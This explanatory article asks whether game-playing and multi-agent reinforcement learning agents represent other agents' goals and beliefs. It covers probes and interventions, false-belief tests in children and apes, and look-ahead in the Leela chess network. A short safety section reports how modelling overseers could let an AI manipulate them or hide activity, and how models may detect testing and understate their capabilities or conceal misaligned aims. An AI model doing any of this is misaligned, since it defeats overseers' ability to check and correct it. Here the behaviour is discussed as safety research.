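# Representations of other agents' goals and beliefs in game-playing and multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

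## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to represent another agent?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game to score well. Many of the best-known agents, for chess, Go, poker and various simulated worlds, learned by playing, without reading any human text. Most of these games have other players, who have their own plans and sometimes cards or pieces that nobody else can see. Machine learning researchers have therefore asked whether such an agent internally represents only a forecast of the other players' next moves, or also something about their goals and beliefs.

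For example, a runner and a guard might play a game in a room with two alcoves. The left alcove holds a gold cup worth 2 points, and the right holds a silver cup worth 1 point. In each round, both players pick an alcove at the same moment. If they pick the same one, the runner gets nothing. If they pick different ones, the runner takes the cup from the alcove it picked, and the guard loses as many points as the runner gains.

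| Points to the runner | Guard stands by the gold | Guard stands by the silver |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes for the gold | 0 | 2 |
| Runner goes for the silver | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the guard knows nothing about this runner and stands by the gold at random in two rounds out of three. The runner then earns an average of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of a point per round by going for the gold and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 by going for the silver, so the guard's average loss is the same whatever the runner does. But suppose this runner goes for the gold 60% of the time. A guard who has noticed can stand by the gold in every round and lose only the silver, in the other 40% of rounds, for an average loss of 0.4. Anticipating the runner reduces the guard's average loss by about a quarter of a point per round. It is also risky, because a runner who notices in turn can go for the silver every time and collect a full point per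 round.

The two-thirds rule is the guard's strategy in an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, the runner goes for the gold in one round out of three. Standing by the gold every time is instead a best response, the strategy that scores highest against one given opponent strategy. The equilibrium guard plays well against every runner without holding information about any of them, so good play alone is poor evidence that a player models its opponent.

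### How agents learn to play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent observes the situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, which for the guard is minus whatever the runner takes. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the situation and gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The goal is to increase the expected sum of rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count more than later ones.

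The same sum, counted from one situation onward, is the value of that situation, and many agents learn to estimate it alongside the policy. This value always depends on the opponent, as a chess position is worth more against a beginner than against a master. A network that learns to estimate values therefore learns something about the players it trained against, even if no part of it recognisably represents them.

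In self-play, an agent's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself, so whatever it learns about other players comes from those copies. Designers don't need human games to train it, and its opponents stay about as strong as it is. In the cup game, one network would play both the runner and the guard. If the runner copy favors the gold, the guard copy learns to stand there. The silver then becomes the better choice, so the runner switches to it and the guard follows. Simple self-play can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Designers of poker programs have used methods that average over the cycle, and in two-player zero-sum games that average approaches an equilibrium.

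Games also differ in what the players can see. Chess and Go have open information, where both sides see the whole position and every past move, and there is a move that is best against the best replies, whatever the opponent is thinking. Other games have hidden information. Poker players conceal their cards, each side in the board game Stratego conceals the ranks of its pieces, and players in the cooperative card game Hanabi see every hand except their own. In such games, a player's actions give the others evidence about what that player holds or knows. Game theorists also put the cup game in this class because neither player sees the other's pick in time to react, which is why both have to randomise.

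### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of intermediate stages called hidden layers. Researchers can record the numerical values in these layers, called activations, and they have two basic tools for working out what the activations stand for. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from the activations. An intervention is a change to the activations, made to see whether the output changes.

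Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both on one agent. The agent learned from reward alone to play Sokoban, a one-player puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. One of their probes predicts, for each square, whether the agent will later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. The probe's only input is g, the 32 activations that one layer of the network holds for that square. For each possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never), the probe has a list of weights wₖ. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, wₖ · g, then picks the answer with the highest score. This probe did far better than a comparison probe given the raw board, which suggests that the network had already computed the answer and the probe only had to read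 it.

For the intervention, the team built puzzles with a long route and a short one, which the agent takes by default. In one set of puzzles, the routes were for the agent's own walk. The team used a second probe of the same kind, which predicts whether the agent will later step onto a square, and from which direction. They added this probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. If the agent's choices depend on these activations, it should now take the long route. It did so in 98.8% of attempts when the team changed the third layer. Random weights of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% of attempts, though that figure varied enormously between random draws. In another set, the routes were for a box, and the team added the weights of the box-pushing probe instead. Steering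 the box was harder. In the third layer, the probe's weights succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and random weights in 4.1%. In the first layer, the gap was smaller, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

The intervention was necessary because a successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, gives several reasons. The probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the fact in question. A powerful enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. Finally, later layers may not use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A guard's network, for instance, might carry the runner's last pick through every layer simply because that pick was part of the input.

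Leftover information of this sort is common enough to matter. Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language-processing networks on artificial tasks and then probed for a property that the tasks did not require. The probes recovered it well above chance even when the property was distributed as random noise, although networks with less capacity picked up less of it. Many researchers prefer linear probes like the one for Sokoban because they think a more complex probe may work out features the network itself never uses, a view that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews. Using a linear probe helps with the third worry but does little about leftover information. When a probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

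### Behavior, goals and beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again. An onlooker who sees only these movements infers that the person is hungry and was looking for food.

The least a guard in the cup game could represent is the runner's behavior. The runner has gone left in 60 of the last 100 rounds, so the guard predicts it will go left. This is behavior prediction, which means forecasting another agent's actions from the situation and that agent's past actions. It can be very accurate even if the guard represents nothing about why the runner goes left.

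Now somebody swaps the cups while both players watch. The tally of past rounds still points left. A guard that represents the runner as being after the gold forecasts right, although it has never seen the runner go there for gold. This is goal attribution: representing what another agent is trying to bring about, as a variable that can be combined with different situations. (Psychologists separate desires from intentions, and "goal" here covers both.)

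Finally, suppose the swap happens while the runner is out of the room, and only the guard sees it. The gold is now on the right, but the runner will go left, where the gold was when the runner last looked. To forecast this from the runner's goal, the guard needs a record of what the runner believes about the world, separate from its own record of how the world is. Keeping such a record is belief attribution. The set-up resembles the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children, in which one character moves another's toy while she is away. A guard that only counts past rounds would also forecast left here, for an unrelated reason, so one correct forecast is weak evidence that a guard represents the runner's beliefs.

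If nobody ever moves the cups, the guard that counts does as well as the guard that attributes goals and beliefs, so training by reward doesn't favor anything more elaborate than a tally. What an agent comes to represent about others should therefore depend a good deal on what it needed to do well in its training games.

### Opponent models that designers build and opponent models that training produces

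An opponent model is anything inside an agent that predicts what another player, whether an opponent or a partner, will do. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) distinguishes explicit modelling, in which the agent has an identifiable model of the other player, from implicit modelling, in which aspects of the other player are encoded in structures that serve some other purpose. One example in the survey is an agent with a set of precomputed policies, each the best against a particular kind of opponent, that can switch between them based on how well each has performed. The agent's choice of policy encodes what kind of opponent it faces, even though the agent never outputs a prediction about that opponent.

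Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent with an explicit model of another player, which uses the agent's own policy to infer that player's hidden goal. In a version of the cup game where the guard can watch the runner's steps, the guard would run its own runner policy once with the gold as the goal and once with the silver, and keep whichever goal makes the observed steps more probable. It is no surprise to find a representation of goals in such an agent, because the designers decided in advance that there would be a goal to infer and a procedure for inferring it.

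Some designs fall between explicit and implicit modelling. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) gave their agent an extra network for information about the opponent, and training for reward determined what it computed. Albrecht and Stone count this as implicit modelling because the agent makes no explicit predictions, even though the designers set aside part of the agent to represent the opponent.

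Agents with no component designed to represent others are more revealing. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a general-purpose memory to cook soup alongside varied partners. Probes could decode from that memory how fast a partner was at each kitchen task, but much less accurately when the agent couldn't influence which task the partner did. Speed is an ability, not a goal or a belief. Because nobody designed this model of the partner, researchers don't know beforehand what form it takes or whether the agent relies on it, so the evidence has to come from probes, interventions and careful tests of behavior.

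### Why the question matters to AI safety

Some AI safety researchers would prefer that certain powerful systems not model people at all. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the example of a system that designs a city's transit network, which people then inspect and approve. If the system has detailed knowledge of transit and none of people, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the design may appeal to them because of that model, so their approval is no longer an independent check. The paper adds that a good psychological model of overseers makes it much easier to manipulate them or hide activity from them, so only a small design change separates a system that models humans from one that manipulates them.

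An examiner testing an AI system is another agent with goals and beliefs, and a system that represents what its examiner knows is better able to conceal things from that examiner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities or conceal misaligned aims.

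Avoiding models of people also has drawbacks, several of which Kumar and Garrabrant concede. Useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want, and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of its designer. Modelling people may also be the best way to achieve high performance. Keeping people out of training gives up human feedback on how a system reasons, which is one way to catch bad reasoning early. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the ability to model others as an asset and lists cooperation and theory of mind among the human capacities that AI designers should copy.

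Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment is significantly less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Studying agents that learn only by playing games can test part of this claim. Most of these agents have never encountered a human, so they won't have detailed models of humans. But if they still develop models of other agents' goals and beliefs, then withholding human data removes knowledge of people while leaving some of the mechanisms that could use it. If they develop only a tally of other agents' moves, withholding human data looks more promising.

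Language models are unsuitable for this check because people often write about one another's beliefs and wishes, and a model that learns to predict their writing can pick up the representations from those descriptions. In a survey that opens *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen reports that linear probes can decode the beliefs of characters in short scenarios from language models' activations, and that steering the models with those probes changes their answers to questions about belief. Nguyen suggests that text containing inferences about minds is a likely origin of these representations. Cicero, which Meta entered in online games of Diplomacy, a negotiation game, in 2022, is unsuitable for the same reason, because it learned to negotiate from messages that human players had written to each other. Networks trained only on the moves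 of human games, such as chess, are a useful comparison because the moves come from people but don't include descriptions of what the players were thinking.

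## What would show that an agent models a mind and not only behavior?

Psychologists have argued about this question since the 1970s, first over chimpanzees and then over small children. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and attributing them helps to predict what others will do. Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, replied that successful predictions would not be enough to show that an animal has a theory of mind, as Bloom and German (2000) recount.

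It is hard to show that an agent models beliefs because most everyday beliefs are true. Suppose a woman wants her marble and correctly believes it is in her basket. An onlooker who knows where the marble is, and that people go to the things they want, can predict that she will go to the basket without considering her beliefs. The facts and her belief lead to different predictions only if she is wrong about where the marble is. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, gave the example of children at a Punch and Judy puppet show who squeal with delight as Punch gets ready to throw a box off a cliff. They saw Judy escape from the box while his back was turned, and they know he thinks she is still inside.

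### The Sally-Anne test

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) turned this idea into the best-known test of its kind in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*. They adapted a puppet play by the psychologists Wimmer and Perner and showed it to autistic children and two comparison groups. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. Children of 5 easily answer correctly that she will look in the basket. Children of 3 consistently expect her to look where the marble really is, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

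Leslie (2000) points out that the correct prediction depends on both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. A child who considers only the desire will pick the box, while one who considers only the belief has no reason to expect Sally to look anywhere.

Bloom and German argued that psychologists should stop using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind. Passing it requires abilities besides theory of mind, and a child may understand a good deal about minds, such as what somebody wants, before it can reason about false beliefs. The child's own knowledge can also get in the way. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites an experiment in which 3-year-olds did significantly better once the researchers removed this "curse of knowledge". Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a subject attributes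 no mental states to others.

### The behavior-rule objection

A subject may also pass a test for the wrong reason. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees sort behavior into abstract categories. A chimpanzee that has often seen pursed lips and bristling hair can treat them as a threat display and expect a charge to follow. But they doubt that any existing experiment shows that chimpanzees also attribute mental states.

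In one such experiment, Hare, Call and Tomasello let a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for food. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen the experimenter hide it, or had seen the hiding place but missed a later move to a new one. Knowing what the dominant knew would explain these results, but so would following a rule about visible behavior: stay away from food if the dominant was present and facing it when the food reached its current place.

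The objection applies well beyond this experiment. Nobody can see knowledge, so a chimpanzee that attributes it must start from something visible, such as which way the other was facing. The chimpanzee could use the same visible pattern to predict the other's behavior directly, so the experiment cannot detect whether it also attributed a mental state. This is often called the logical problem, and Povinelli and Vonk think extra control conditions cannot solve it. Hare and colleagues tried a control in which a different dominant, who had not watched the hiding, came for the food. A subordinate could respond correctly by following a rule about who had been present.

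Similarly, if the runner in the cup game doesn't see the swap and the guard correctly predicts that the runner will go left, the guard may only have learned that runners go to the side where they last faced the gold.

### Goggles, buckets and trick barriers

One way to test for this is to remove the behavioral cues that the subject could have learned from. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed an experiment with two pairs of goggles, one opaque and one see-through, that look the same from the outside except for the color of their rims. Chimpanzees first wear both pairs themselves, without seeing anyone else in them. They separately learn to take hints about hidden food from a trainer who was in the room when an assistant hid it. In the test trials, two trainers stay in the room while the food is hidden, each wearing a different pair. A chimpanzee that prefers the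 hint from the trainer in see-through goggles can't have learned this by watching how people in goggles behave. Heyes also specified that experimenters should not consistently reward either choice in these trials, so that the animals could not learn the answer during the test.

Povinelli and Vonk endorsed a version with a red and a blue bucket. They said that the cue in such tests must be arbitrary and that the subject must never have seen others act in association with it.

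Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, combined this idea with a false-belief story. They gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans experience of a cloth barrier. The barrier was opaque for about half of the apes and see-through from close up for the others, but both kinds looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video. In it, an actor sees someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. The costumed character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The actor returns and reaches toward the space between the boxes.

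During that 6-second reach, the team measured how long each ape looked at the box where the actor had last seen the object (T) and how long it looked at the other box (D). The score (T − D)/(T + D) is above zero if the ape looked longer at the first box. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque scored above zero on average (p = 0.019) and higher than the other group (p = 0.033), which showed no reliable preference. The evidence is modest because only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the reach, and there was no difference in which box they looked at first.

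The result counts against the simplest rule, that agents search where they last saw a thing, because the two groups saw identical actions and expected different things. Kano and colleagues concede that a more elaborate rule would still fit. The apes may have learned that the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then expected the actor to search at the last place it had a clear view of. This rule doesn't involve seeing as an experience, but it predicts most of the same behavior.

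Results with other animals and methods are mixed. In earlier studies, chimpanzees failed to use their experience of a visor or mask when begging for food, but succeeded with a trick screen when competing for food. Dogs failed a barrier test in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (2024). Looking back after 20 years on an earlier book about chimpanzee minds, Povinelli wrote that his optimism about settling such questions by experiment "requires considerable dampening".

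### Minimal theory of mind

Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, rejects as a false alternative the assumption, common on both sides of this dispute, that a subject either represents beliefs or merely generalises about behavior. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes something in between. Butterfill and Apperly looked for something that could stand in for belief as a foul smell stands in for toxicity. Someone who doesn't know what a toxin is can still avoid most spoiled food by avoiding foul smells.

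Their answer uses two simple relations. An agent encounters an object when the object is close enough and well enough lit, with nothing opaque in the way. It registers an object at a location if it most recently encountered the object there. Four principles connect these relations to action:

1. Bodily movements form units that are directed at goals. A goal here is just an outcome, such as having the cup, and not an intention in somebody's head.
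2. An agent can't direct its actions at an object that it has never encountered.
3. An agent succeeds in acting on an object only if it registers the object where it really is.
4. An agent that registers an object in the wrong place acts as if the object were there.

Sally registers the marble in the basket, so by the last principle she will look there. A child could pass the test this way without understanding beliefs as representations of the world. A guard that kept track of where the runner last encountered the gold would likewise count as attributing beliefs, even if it did not represent them as beliefs.

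Mistakes about identity distinguish belief from registration. Suppose Charly and Samantha are the same person, but Mitch doesn't know this. He can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is there. Registration, however, simply relates Mitch to a person and a place, so if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, whatever name he knows her by. An agent that can represent only registrations therefore can't understand why Mitch keeps searching for Samantha. Butterfill and Apperly propose such cases as a test for full attribution of beliefs. Few games depend on such mistakes. Players are usually uncertain about where something is or which card another player holds, and registration can cover both once it extends to properties other than location.

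Butterfill and Apperly also concede that prediction alone can never rule out that an agent is just a good enough reader of behavior. They imagine a demon that knows everybody's entire past behavior and every regularity in it, and so predicts what people will do without any theory of mind. They suggest looking for side effects of representing minds. For example, adults are slower and less accurate at counting the dots they can see if an irrelevant onlooker sees a different number, which would be odd if they represented only behavior. However, Gurney notes that replacing the onlooker with an arrow has the same effect on response times, so the slowdown may come from ordinary shifts of attention.

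### Two goals, two beliefs and a missing case

The cup game can show what a model of goals and beliefs offers over a list of rules. In this version, runners head for the cup they collect, without trying to outguess the guard. Those in red scarves collect gold and those in gray scarves collect silver, but nobody tells the guard this. Before each round, the runner looks at both alcoves and leaves the room. In half of the rounds, somebody then swaps the cups, so their true positions don't predict where the runner will go. The guard sees all of this and trains on three of the four possible cases.

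| Runner's scarf | Where the runner last saw the gold | Where the runner goes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | Left | Training |
| Red | Right | Right | Training |
| Gray | Left | Right | Training |
| Gray | Right | Left | Test |

A guard that stores one action for each pair of cues has no entry for the test case. Borrowing from similar entries would mislead it, because the runner went right in both training cases that share a cue with the test case.

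Adding the evidence from the two cues also fails. Let g be +1 for a red scarf and −1 for a gray one, let b be +1 if the runner last saw the gold on the left and −1 if on the right, and let a positive score mean that the runner will go left. The only weighted sum that gives +1, −1 and −1 for the three training cases is −1 + g + b. For the test case, the sum is −3, a confident but wrong prediction that the runner will go right.

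A goal-belief model assumes that a runner goes where it believes the cup it wants is. In training, a gray runner saw the gold cup on the left, which meant the silver cup was on the right, and it went right. So gray runners want silver. In the test case, the gray runner last saw the silver cup on the left, so the model predicts that it will go left, even if a swap has since put the silver cup on the right. The score, g × b, is +1.

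A correct forecast doesn't prove that the guard models the runner's goals and beliefs, because the rule "left if g and b are equal, otherwise right" fits every case without referring to either. More cups and alcoves make such shortcuts harder to find. With ten kinds of runner, each after a different cup, and 50 arrangements of the cups, a table covering every combination has 500 entries. A guard that models goals and beliefs needs to see each kind of runner only once to learn which cup it wants.

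Povinelli and Vonk could reply that the guard has learned a general rule about behavior, that runners go to where they last faced the kind of cup they usually collect. But one part of that rule works like a goal and another works like a registered location, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the rule.

### Formal definitions

Several papers from 2026 try to define a theory of mind precisely. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) separates a theory of mind, θ, from the models μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on that it generates for particular situations. A model of one runner choosing between two alcoves has a fixed set of parts, but the theory has to produce models for any number of agents, including agents who reason about one another. The paper therefore treats θ as a small programming language, called memo, with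 built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", and treats reasoning about a situation as writing a program in that language. A reduced language, θ₃, represents a 3-year-old who can't yet represent false beliefs. By this standard, a guard that copes with all four cases above but with no other game has a good model but may not have a theory of mind.

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) bases its definition on principles from psychology, neuroscience and AI. Two of them are that a machine should keep updating its models of others from experience, and that it should use its own way of thinking to simulate agents about which it has no evidence. Cuzzolin also wants the machine to explain behavior as well as predict it. Most game-playing networks would struggle to do this because they output moves and values, not explanations.

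Gurney's causal model covers when an agent should use theory of mind, but not how theory of mind works. The model requires that the players know different things, because otherwise there is nothing to reason about. Gurney also points to simulations in which very simple automata, with a fixed number of states and a few rules for moving between them, evolved to cooperate, coordinate and fight. Such social behavior is therefore not evidence that an agent models minds.

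### Six tests for a trained agent

These definitions set very different standards, so testing for each component separately is more informative. Research on children and apes suggests five tests that also apply to trained networks. Access to a network's activations makes a sixth possible, the intervention test.

| Test | What researchers find if the agent passes |
|---|---|
| Input test | Its activations hold information about the other player that goes beyond what the same probe can read from the input |
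| Own-plan test | This information is distinct from the agent's plan for its own actions |
| Transfer test | The information stays accurate with new opponents and in new situations |
| False-belief test | What the agent represents the other as believing can differ from the true state of the world |
| Combination test | Goal and belief together predict actions in pairings that the agent has never met |
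| Intervention test | Changing the information changes the agent's choice in the expected direction |

The input test is the easiest to pass. It rules out a network that only relays its input, but a category of behavior such as "threat display" also goes beyond the raw input, so Povinelli and Vonk would not count passing as evidence of anything mental.

The own-plan test matters most for agents trained by self-play, which could predict an opponent by working out what they would do themselves. Supporters of simulation theory would object that people understand one another this way too. On their view, as Cuzzolin describes it, people run their own reasoning with somebody else's beliefs and desires. The goggles and bucket experiments likewise reward subjects for projecting their own experience. Researchers can separate simulation from mere copying by testing cases where the other player wants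 or knows something different, since only a simulation that takes in that difference will depart from the agent's own plan.

Heyes recommended transfer tests for animals, in which the mental state stays the same while the visible cues for it change. How new the cues must be is debatable, and Povinelli and Vonk's two conditions are about as strict as any proposed. Researchers can verify that a cue is new more easily for a network than for an ape, because they can keep a complete record of what the network encountered in training but not of everything the ape has experienced.

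Passing the false-belief test doesn't show that an agent represents beliefs, because it might represent only registrations or follow a rule about where agents last saw things. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, argue that the test is also a poor way to settle whether animals attribute seeing, because believing is a more advanced state. An agent could therefore fail the test even though it tracks what its opponent can see. As the four cases showed, an agent can pass the combination test by a numerical shortcut when there are few goals and few beliefs.

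The intervention test bears most directly on the logical problem. Bugnyar and colleagues see promise in the psychologist Andrew Whiten's idea that a mind-reader has an intervening variable, an internal state linking what it observes to how it responds. Researchers have to infer such a variable from an ape's behavior, but in a network they can look for one that responds to many different cues, change it, and see whether the forecast of the other player and the agent's own move both change. Povinelli and Vonk would still ask whether the variable stands for a mental state or a category of behavior, since they regard both as intervening variables.

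A failed intervention isn't conclusive either. A guard could represent exactly what the runner wants and still play the equilibrium strategy, so changing the representation wouldn't change its behavior. For a similar reason, Gurney judges agents by the accuracy of their beliefs about what others know, not by their actions. Interventions can also produce false positives, since random changes sometimes pushed the Sokoban agent onto the long route.

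An agent that only predicts its opponent's next move can pass the input, own-plan and intervention tests. It can also pass the transfer test if the new games resemble the old ones. To show that an agent attributes goals, the tests must include situations where the same goal calls for a different action, such as when somebody swaps the cups in full view. For belief attribution, the agent must also pass the false-belief test, and the combination test should have enough cases to make shortcuts unlikely.

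## Do chess and Go networks represent the opponent's replies?

Both players in chess and Go see the whole board, so neither can be mistaken about where a piece is, and the false-belief test doesn't apply. But players still have to consider their opponent's replies. Giving up a knight, for example, can win or lose the game depending on whether the opponent has a good answer. Chess programs have traditionally handled this by searching, which means trying out a move, the replies to it and the answers to those replies on an internal board. Programmers wrote that procedure, so it is little evidence of what training produces. A neural network that picks a move without searching is more informative, because anything it computes about replies came from training.

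### A chess engine without its search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine based on the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a new network design added more than 100 rating points to Leela and led to tournament wins over Stockfish, the long-time computer chess champion.

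In matches, Leela combines search with a neural network. Most research on its internals studies only the policy network, which runs once per position. A bot using this network alone, without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best humans.

The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Transformers split their input into pieces called tokens, and here each of the 64 squares is one token. Each square has its own 768 activations, and 15 layers update them in turn. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. For every board position, a head computes 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, that set how much information the first square takes from the second. After the last layer, the network scores each possible move using the activations of only two squares,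 the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. The activations of those two squares are therefore a good place to look for a representation of a future move.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested that guess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Two features of their network limit what it could represent about an opponent. It learned by imitating the results of an earlier Leela's searches in self-play games, so every opponent in its training data was also a Leela. The original network takes in the last eight positions, but the team retrained it slightly to use only the current one, so it has no record of how its opponent has been playing.

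### Finding the player's next move but one

The team wanted positions that a network could not easily solve by rule of thumb. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a listed best line for both sides, and applied three filters:

1. A much smaller Leela network had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
2. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
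3. The small network had to give the opponent's reply, the 2nd move of the line, at least 50%. Otherwise the 3rd move would depend on which reply came.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the set. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

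The main experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the team made a corrupted copy by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that cut the full network's probability for the original solution to below 10% but barely affected the small network's output, so that the solution failed for a subtle reason. They then ran the full network on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If the solution's probability fell, that square had held information the network needed.

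They measured the fall in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Patching the landing square of the 3rd move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they patched the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the 1st move's landing square and the square they had altered. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. In later layers, the 3rd move's square lost its importance and the 1st move's square became the most influential.

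One attention head, L12H12 (the 12th head in the 12th layer), seems to move much of this information from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st's. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight for this transfer is the head's largest. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the paths of knights, bishops or rooks. The team blocked the heads that matched the piece making the 3rd move, so that the network could not use them to work out what the piece would do from its new square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves.

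The team also trained a probe to name the 3rd move's landing square. For each candidate square y, it compares that square's activations, h_y, with those of the 1st move's landing square, h₁:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

Training sets the two matrices U and V, and the probe's answer is the square with the highest score. This answer was correct in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe was correct in only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

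All this is strong evidence that the network works out its own move after next and uses the result. In the knight puzzle, the rook can give mate only because Black's pawn has left the h-file to take the knight, so a network that finds the rook move must somehow take the capture into account. But it might do so by recognising a familiar mating pattern as a whole, without representing the capture as a separate event.

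### The missing second move

Jenner and colleagues found that patching the landing square of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect, though the reply should be represented if the network plays through the line in its hidden layers. In most puzzles this square is the same as the 1st move's, so they checked the 17% in which the two differ, and the 2nd move's square did not stand out there either. The attention head L12H12 also gave no evidence that the network represents the reply, since cutting its link from the 3rd move's square to the 2nd's mattered even less than cutting the link to the 1st's.

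They are unsure why but suggest two possible reasons. One is that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, which the third filter more or less guarantees. Patching can reveal only information that differs between the original and the corrupted copy. If Black would take the knight in both, swapping activations leaves the reply unchanged.

The other is that losing track of the opponent's best reply would not make the 1st move look any worse. This follows from how replies enter the value of a move. Against best play, a move m is worth only what is left after the most damaging reply r:

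value(m) = minimum over r of value(m, r)

Suppose a sacrifice is worth 0.9 to White after Black's best reply and 1.0 after any other. If the calculation leaves out Black's best reply, the sacrifice's value rises to 1.0. Leaving out White's own winning follow-up lowers the value, because White picks the follow-up with the highest value. If the next best follow-up is worth 0.2, the sacrifice's value falls to 0.2. An experiment that looks for falls in the probability of the right move will therefore tend to detect the player's own later moves and miss the opponent's, even in a network that represents both equally well.

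The null result is therefore weak evidence that Leela ignores replies. A fairer experiment would use tempting moves that a single strong reply refutes. If Leela considers the reply, patching it away should make the bad move more probable. Researchers could also add a reply that does not exist and see whether a good move becomes less probable.

### Longer lines, and replies that a probe can read

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied how the same network represents moves further ahead. Patching the 5th move's square had a clear effect in most kinds of puzzle, and attention head L12H12 helped carry information back from that square. The 7th move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe for the move did only slightly better than a probe on a random network.

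Cruz also found that the network considers more than one line. In about 600 puzzles, it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the 3rd move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the two lines compete.

Even with these longer lines, the opponent's moves remained hard to find by patching. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found no group in which the 2nd or 4th move's square played a significant direct role when it was separate from the other moves' squares. Patching the 3rd move's square had the weakest effect when that move captured the piece the opponent had just moved, so both moves landed on the same square.

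By contrast, probes could decode both the player's and the opponent's moves with high accuracy in puzzles whose first five moves all land on different squares. Accuracy was usually highest after layer 13. The network therefore holds information about the opponent's replies, though Cruz suspects that it uses this information indirectly.

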